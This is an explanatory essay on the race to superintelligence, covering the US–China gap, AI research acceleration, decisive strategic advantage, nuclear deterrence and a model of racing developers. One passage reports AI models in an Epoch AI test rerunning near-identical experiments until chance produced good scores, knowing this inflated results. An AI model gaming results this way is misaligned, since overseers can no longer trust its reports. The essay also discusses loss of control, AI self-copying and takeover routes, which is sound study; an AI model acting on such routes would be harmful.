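# The race to superintelligence and the case for controlling it

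## What is the argument for controlling the development of advanced AI?

The race to superintelligence is a competition among a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, to build AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists fear that the winner could gain lasting power over everyone else. Others fear that competitors will rush and build an AI that nobody can stop. People with either fear tend to conclude that someone should control how this technology develops, but what they mean by control ranges from winning the race to banning superintelligence by treaty.

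### What the words mean

An AI model is a computer program that people train rather than write line by line. The developer sets up a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, and an automatic procedure uses vast amounts of data and practice to change them until the program's outputs improve. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its parameters. Training and running a model both require processing power, called compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can download and run it. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time.

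Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a capable person can. Superintelligence goes well beyond that. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that some experts use the term for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds, and others for AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence.

Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to act in line with its operators' goals. If a system is badly aligned but people can still switch it off, they can try to fix it. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes, is much worse. It could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself onto computers its makers don't run, or gradually, if organisations handed over one decision after another until they could no longer manage without the system.

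In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Human researchers would no longer determine how quickly AI improves, so a developer that reached this point slightly before its rivals might keep widening its lead.

US government documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, while most researchers and companies keep the single word "superintelligence" for AI beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that pursues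 human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so a federal paper on "Super Intelligence" may concern only software already on sale. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

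### Who could build it

As of December 2026, the most likely candidates are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they are close together. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind on 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

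The Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are some months behind, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a lag of 93 days. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters a month earlier. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives, so any single figure depends partly on how long ago the current best one was released.

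According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Particular skills can lag more than general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

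Three to seven months is a fair summary of the gap between models the public can use. The gap between the best models inside each laboratory matters most for a race, but outsiders are mostly guessing at it because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The gap in compute is much wider. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise describes democracies as far ahead in compute, but Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

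### The argument, premise by premise

The case for control usually arrives in one piece. It is easier to judge when taken apart:

1. Superintelligence may come soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Whoever holds it first could gain decisive power over everyone else.
3. Haste raises the risk of disaster.
4. Only a few companies and states are able to build it.
5. Other people can influence what those few do.
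6. So they should, and before superintelligence exists.

Some of the most direct evidence that superintelligence may come soon concerns AI's part in its own development. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for about eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data from the company. According to *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Wu, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks perhaps twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed this mainly to AI-assisted research rather than to faster growth in compute. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though it saw signs that this might change. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence before publication, so outsiders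 cannot easily check the finding. Even if the finding is correct, it covers the speed of progress at only one company, which makes an early arrival more plausible but does not establish a date.

The claim about decisive power goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". The supposed route has two steps. Recursive self-improvement first turns a small lead in AI into an unbridgeable one, and the leader's AI then designs weapons and defences that leave rivals helpless. Whether either step would work is a large question of its own. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, showed how much people pack into it when they urge the United States to race. They need it to be true that:

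- AI could in principle give a state such an advantage
- it would be good for the United States to have it first
- the country could get it soon enough to justify the cost
- trying would still be the best policy once rivals had reacted.

Advocates mostly argue for the last of these and give the others less attention. Someone could accept the first two and still think the race is a terrible idea, because China might respond with its own project or even a pre-emptive strike.

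The premise about haste does not depend on the one about power. A developer that fears losing has a reason to cut testing short, and a system released before anyone has solved alignment might escape control. Mateusz points out that an AI system could be capable of wrecking civilisation without being reliable enough to give the country that built it an advantage. Doubting that AI could lead to world domination is therefore not enough to reject the case for control.

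The claim that few actors can build superintelligence looks right today, given who owns the compute and the models, but it applies only to the frontier at a given moment. If open-weight models keep matching closed ones within months, any particular ability spreads soon after it first appears, and anyone who wants to control it has only those months to act.

Frontier developers need chips, staff, customers and government permission, so the people who provide these can influence them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a small example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Amodei, who has a stake in the matter, says that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second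 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic also builds ever stronger models, which draws competitors into the race as well as encouraging them to adopt good practices.

The first five statements don't quite establish the sixth, which also depends on the unstated premise that control would do less harm than it prevents. This is far from obvious, because control might itself give a few people enormous power or delay medical advances. Much of the disagreement is about this premise, and the case for it differs with each form of control.

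### What "control" could mean

The proposals fall into five groups:

- **Winning first.** A country or alliance reaches superintelligence ahead of everyone else and uses its position to set the rules.
- **Restricting inputs.** Governments keep advanced chips and know-how away from those they don't trust.
- **Deterrence.** States threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.
- **Joint slowing.** Developers hold back together so that safety work can keep up.
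- **Agreement between states.** Governments limit or halt development by treaty, with some way of checking on one another.

People often combine them. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, democratic governments to work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls. He opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and partly because he believes careful developers can build it safely. By Mowshowitz's account, he also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

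### Three schools of opinion

The form of control that looks sensible depends heavily on the premises one accepts. Amadori and colleagues sorted expert statements into three "doctrines". Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence within years and think the first to build it will be able to disarm any opponent with little effort. They also assume that its operators will keep it under control. Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and the power but expect humanity to lose control, with extinction or permanent subjugation as the likely result. Supporters of the replacement doctrine, a looser family of views, expect AI to take over some or most human work, for better or worse, while states, markets and the balance of power survive in recognisable form.

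The first two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. According to Amadori and colleagues, nearly all experts who consider superintelligence feasible in the near term agree that nobody could control an unaligned one. The two camps disagree about whether researchers will solve alignment in time. Someone who expects them to succeed has a reason to want the right country to win, while someone who expects them to fail has no reason to want any winner at all. For the replacement camp, most of the argument fails at the second premise, and ordinary regulation of a powerful industry may be enough.

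Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company in London. They didn't count how many experts belong to each camp, and they acknowledge that many hedge. They list estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from 0% (Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject). Anthropic's chief executive puts it at 10 to 25%, including deliberate misuse. He fits two of the camps because he takes the danger seriously but still wants democracies to be ahead in AI development.

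### Why anyone would race towards a danger

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers two simple explanations for why those involved might keep racing even if they all know it is dangerous. The two explanations lead to different remedies.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented.

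**Table 1. A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

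In a variant of the game with one payoff changed, racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the lone winner might lose control of what it has built.

**Table 2. A trust dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A does better by holding back when *p* is above one half. In Table 1, racing is worth 4*p* + 1, which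 is more than 3*p* however much A trusts B.

So reassurance can work in a trust dilemma, because neither side has a reason to start racing if each can see that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance isn't enough, and someone has to change the payoffs. A dependable penalty of 3 for racing while the other side holds back would cut the payoff for doing so from 5 to 2, which turns the first table into the second.

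Fuller models allow for the fact that real races have more than two players, who move many times and can choose how much care to take. But even the small tables help in assessing a claim that Mateusz finds common among advocates of racing, that China will race whatever the United States does. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Mateusz warned that this could start the race it was meant to respond to. His warning makes sense if the two countries are in something like Table 2, where each side will race if it believes the other will, rather than Table 1, where each will race whatever it believes.

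## Would the first to build superintelligence gain a decisive advantage?

The idea that superintelligence would give its first owner power over everyone else grew out of an older idea about machines that design machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the explosion might take only days or hours.

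In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom connected the intelligence explosion to world politics and coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for world domination. A project with that advantage could form what Bostrom had described in a 2005 article as a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. That power could be a dictator, an AI or a democratic world government, so a singleton isn't bad by definition. Bostrom treated the project's willingness to form one as a separate question.

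He tied both ideas to the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins and face no rival of similar ability. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together, copying each other and poaching each other's staff. If it lasts months or years, a lot depends on the size of the leader's head start.

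In Bostrom's simple model of that speed, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the system does the research itself, effort grows along with its intelligence. Growth then becomes at least exponential unless improvements get harder to find.

Pimpale thinks a takeoff with today's technology would probably take months or years, because each new model takes a long time to train. The idea that it could take hours came from people who expected AI to consist of explicit code that could quickly rewrite itself. Pimpale calls a takeoff of months or years "slow", though Bostrom would have called it moderate. This causes confusion, because someone who predicts a slow takeoff may mean one that lasts eighteen months.

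### What a head start is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable (2 to the power of 6/12). If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable (2 to the power of 6). In general, the ratio is 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

**Table 3. How many times more capable the leader is**

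| Capability doubles every | Six months behind | Three months behind | Two weeks behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| 1 month | 64 | 8 | 1.4 |

The gap opens during the first six months of the leader's fast period. The leader doubles six times, while the follower, still growing slowly, only reaches the level at which the leader's fast growth began. Once the follower speeds up too, the gap stays at a factor of 64.

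The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. A spy who cuts the lag from six months to two weeks brings the factor back down to 1.4, even with monthly doubling. The example also assumes that the fast period lasts long enough. If progress hit a ceiling after three doublings, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about eight until the follower reached the same ceiling. The hardest assumption to judge is that capability turns into power, because nobody knows what an AI 64 times as capable would do for an economy or an army.

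### AI research that speeds itself up

For the doubling time to fall from a year to a month, AI would have to take over AI research. Suppose AI systems do all the research at one company. When they double their own efficiency, the company gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Progress keeps accelerating if that extra research delivers the next doubling sooner than the last, but slows down if good ideas have become so scarce that the next doubling still takes longer. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the debate about which would happen rests on shakier data than most people realise, and they want more experiments.

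The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had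 already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the models Anthropic hadn't released are included. Rivals might miss the early months of a takeoff in the same way.

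A doubling of overall progress also implies that AI is speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better software. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
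2. Software research needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the output takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Cotra allows for a range at each step and estimates a speed-up of very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12 times. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these are consistent with Cotra's estimate.

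By the same arithmetic, today's acceleration is far from the bottom row of Table 3. Moving from yearly to monthly doubling requires twelve times the pace. If compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve 23 times as fast, and researchers' labour would have to speed up more than 500-fold (23 squared), even before ideas became scarcer. People could then do only about one part in 500 of the work, because anything they kept doing at human speed would hold up the rest. A model this simple may well break down at such extremes, but it suggests that a six-month lead becomes enormous only if AI can do practically all of the research by itself. At twice the old pace, doubling takes six months instead of a year, and the lead is worth a factor of 2.

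### How close AI is to doing the research alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. It also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

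Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, and their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of handing it to AI. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still couldn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only hard part.

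Other tests had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026; discussed in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's assessment of public models in November, included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried November's two strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's own work. Both fell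 short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. A company can get much faster while people still choose the ideas and check the results, which seems to be roughly what is happening now. The dispute is over how long people will remain necessary.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group means roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Previously, even Daniel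 Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The METR study did the most to change their minds. They read it as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening so soon. Their forecast therefore depends on METR's finding, and if the withheld evidence turned out to have a more ordinary explanation, much of the case for 2027 would disappear. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved, and a forecast that moves this far in three months can move back. But several of the group's other methods, such as extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI already does, also give dates between late 2027 and the middle of 2028. The evidence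 makes nearly complete automation within a few years a serious possibility. It is much weaker on what happens next, because Ho and Whitfill say nobody has measured the returns to research after that point well.

### Theft and imitation

Even a very fast takeoff helps the leader only if others can't copy it. In the influential essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the strongest version of the case for decisive advantage. But he also argues that American labs guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms, or steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues agree that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

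Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing anything. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph of how performance improved as the model used more compute, and the graph alone made it much easier for others to build something similar. If a company sells access to its model, competitors can also train their own models on its answers. This is one reason to expect that the gaps of a few months between today's public models won't grow.

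A leader can make it harder for rivals to catch up by keeping its best models to itself. Anthropic told METR that it had withheld evidence to keep back information that could help other developers catch up. During a fast takeoff, a single theft quickly loses its value. If capability doubles every month, a stolen model is half as capable as the leader's newest one after a month and an eighth as capable after three. The thief needs either a permanent source inside the company or enough chips to keep up on its own. A country with far less compute would run fewer copies of a stolen AI researcher and get less research out of them.

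A developer that failed to protect its secrets would therefore probably not gain a decisive advantage, because others could steal them. If a developer did keep its secrets through the critical months, the outcome would depend on what its lead allowed it to do in the physical world.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could in principle come to dominate the world without threatening anyone, by growing faster than the others. Economies have mostly grown exponentially, and if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. Forethought argues that AGI could make growth faster than exponential. Today a country can't turn its output directly into more workers, but a country with AGI could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people. What those chips and robots produced would then pay for more of them. Forethought acknowledges that most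 economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up very much.

Small differences in output between countries can become huge if a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. In Forethought's simple model of this, a country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the bigger one grows at 2% a year at first and the smaller one at 1%. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and just under 2. The formula gives the bigger country infinite output in year 50, so it can describe only the period before physical limits take over, but by year 49 the bigger country already produces 98% of the total.

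Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc made up of everyone else unless its share rose above half. Forethought thinks AI could raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, the American share would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

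But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Forethought replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand a temporary loss. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, that country's share would not change.

Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales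 by its own companies year after year. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to act together against authoritarian states.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) suggests that inventing a technology first may matter less than people assume. Ding argues that countries have overtaken their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Germany led in much of the science behind the second industrial revolution, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers, used machine tools in more industries, and pulled ahead over several decades.

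Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners got little out of electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals and power companies adopt new systems only as fast as they can establish that the systems are safe. Some knowledge also comes only from real-world experiments, which greater intelligence can't speed up.

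The usual reply is that electric motors couldn't redesign the factory, whereas AGI could by definition do the planning, training and management itself. A government that feared for its survival also wouldn't wait for ordinary commercial adoption. This reply has some force, and AI companies are the best example, since they put their own models to work almost immediately. But it is much stronger for software than for physical industry. Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and rivals could use that time to copy the leader. Robots that build more robots would eventually shorten the wait, but existing factories would have to build the first generation.

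A leader could claim unowned resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more resources than all the others. Forethought thinks this would mainly let an already dominant country stay dominant, unless a slight lead were enough to take nearly everything.

### Military superiority

Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage would be military. He writes that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons day and night, and that they might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old rate.

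Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a 20- to 30-year lead in technology can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops but better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. None of the coalition's technology was beyond Iraq's understanding. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is very rapid.

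The analogy leaves out two things. The coalition had already built its superior weapons in quantity and trained people to use them, whereas a leader in AI might at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap, but that depends on how quickly anyone could build the factories. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and a state that has them can lose every conventional battle and still inflict unbearable damage on the winner.

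Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in the race could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent without serious losses of its own. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones to slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Pimpale's analysis is useful here because it asks what each route would actually require. Pimpale lists eight: a disarming strike on nuclear forces, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and unknown unknowns. The first part of the series doesn't deliver verdicts on them, but it sets out questions to ask about each:

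- Is it plausible as a way to dominate the world?
- Does it rely on technology that people already expect, or on a fundamental breakthrough?
- Who could use it?
- What materials does it need?
- For how long would someone have to control the superintelligence?
- How could others defend themselves?

Cyberweapons look most dangerous in terms of the materials and time required, since the attacker needs little more than computers. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence. But attackers would have to keep this ability secret, because defenders who knew about it could disconnect or repair their systems. A disarming strike would require much more equipment, because the attacker would have to build sensors, drones and interceptors, and a large programme is hard to hide.

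According to Pimpale, an attacker would also need to overcome nuclear retaliation to gain a decisive advantage. Deterrence works if the victim's leaders are alive and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons survive, and the retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. The attacker would need to remove at least one of those conditions. It might kill the leadership, destroy the weapons, or protect its own people with missile defences and shelters.

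Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will let a state reliably destroy or block a rival's nuclear weapons. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) they argue that submarines are hard to find because of the physics of the ocean, which better software can't change. States can move their land-based launchers, build decoys, jam sensors and add backups to their command systems. Missile defence has to stop nearly everything, while the attacker can add cheap decoys and more warheads. Above all, a leader considering a first strike would need to be almost certain it would work, and nobody can rehearse one under real conditions.

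Destroying a country's entire nuclear arsenal in a first strike would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose the country has 300 weapons and the strike destroys each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none do is about 5%. For a 90% chance that none survive, the strike would have to destroy each weapon with a probability of about 99.965%. The attacker could miss a few if it had good missile defences, but it would have to be just as sure that those would work.

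The weak point in that calculation is its assumption of independence. If superintelligence found a single flaw that disabled every weapon at once, the probabilities wouldn't multiply and one success would be enough. Aschenbrenner mentions this possibility, and nobody can rule out inventions that nobody has thought of. Pimpale's partial answer is that the first dangerous technologies from superintelligence will probably be ones people can already imagine, because those are easier to reach. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, some 30 years before anyone built one. If that pattern holds, nuclear states have some chance to prepare, with the help of their own, slightly worse AI. Preparation might mean more warheads and quicker launch decisions, which would make an accidental war more likely even if no one gained a decisive advantage.

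For these reasons, a lead of a few months looks unlikely to be enough to disarm a major nuclear power, unless takeoff is very fast and the leader needs little new hardware. A lead of several years could be enough. A much smaller lead might be enough against countries without nuclear weapons.

An advantage gives its holder control over others only if the holder is willing to use it. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. In the early years of the Cold War, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the Soviet Union did not, and some senior American officers wanted to attack before that changed. President Eisenhower refused, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Someone is more likely to use a method that kills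 fewer people, and a superintelligence that could disarm a rival without killing anyone would remove Eisenhower's objection.

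## How does competition change the care developers take?

Developers who expect a decisive advantage can race for it even if none exists. Whether the race leads to disaster depends on how much care they give up. Tables 1 and 2 can't show this because their only options are racing and holding back. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer choose its own level of care, and later researchers have extended it in several ways.

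### A race in which care costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

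A team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for lower skill. If *µ* is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a careful team of any strength by being careless enough.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

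Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth the difference, *se*. The expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
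- **The loss.** With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as they gain more than they lose. They stop when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, two teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero, while five teams choose a safety level of 2/5, which makes the risk 60%. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

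Armstrong and his co-authors thought the case where teams don't know their own capability was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there.

### What the teams know

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, its safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones because they would rarely win otherwise.

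When there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3. Its safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 1/3. In general, the risk is 1 − (*µ* × *n*)/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1. Above that value, some teams reach complete safety and the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

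If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's level *s*, so its AI would work with a probability below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), without the last term if *µ* is below *e*.

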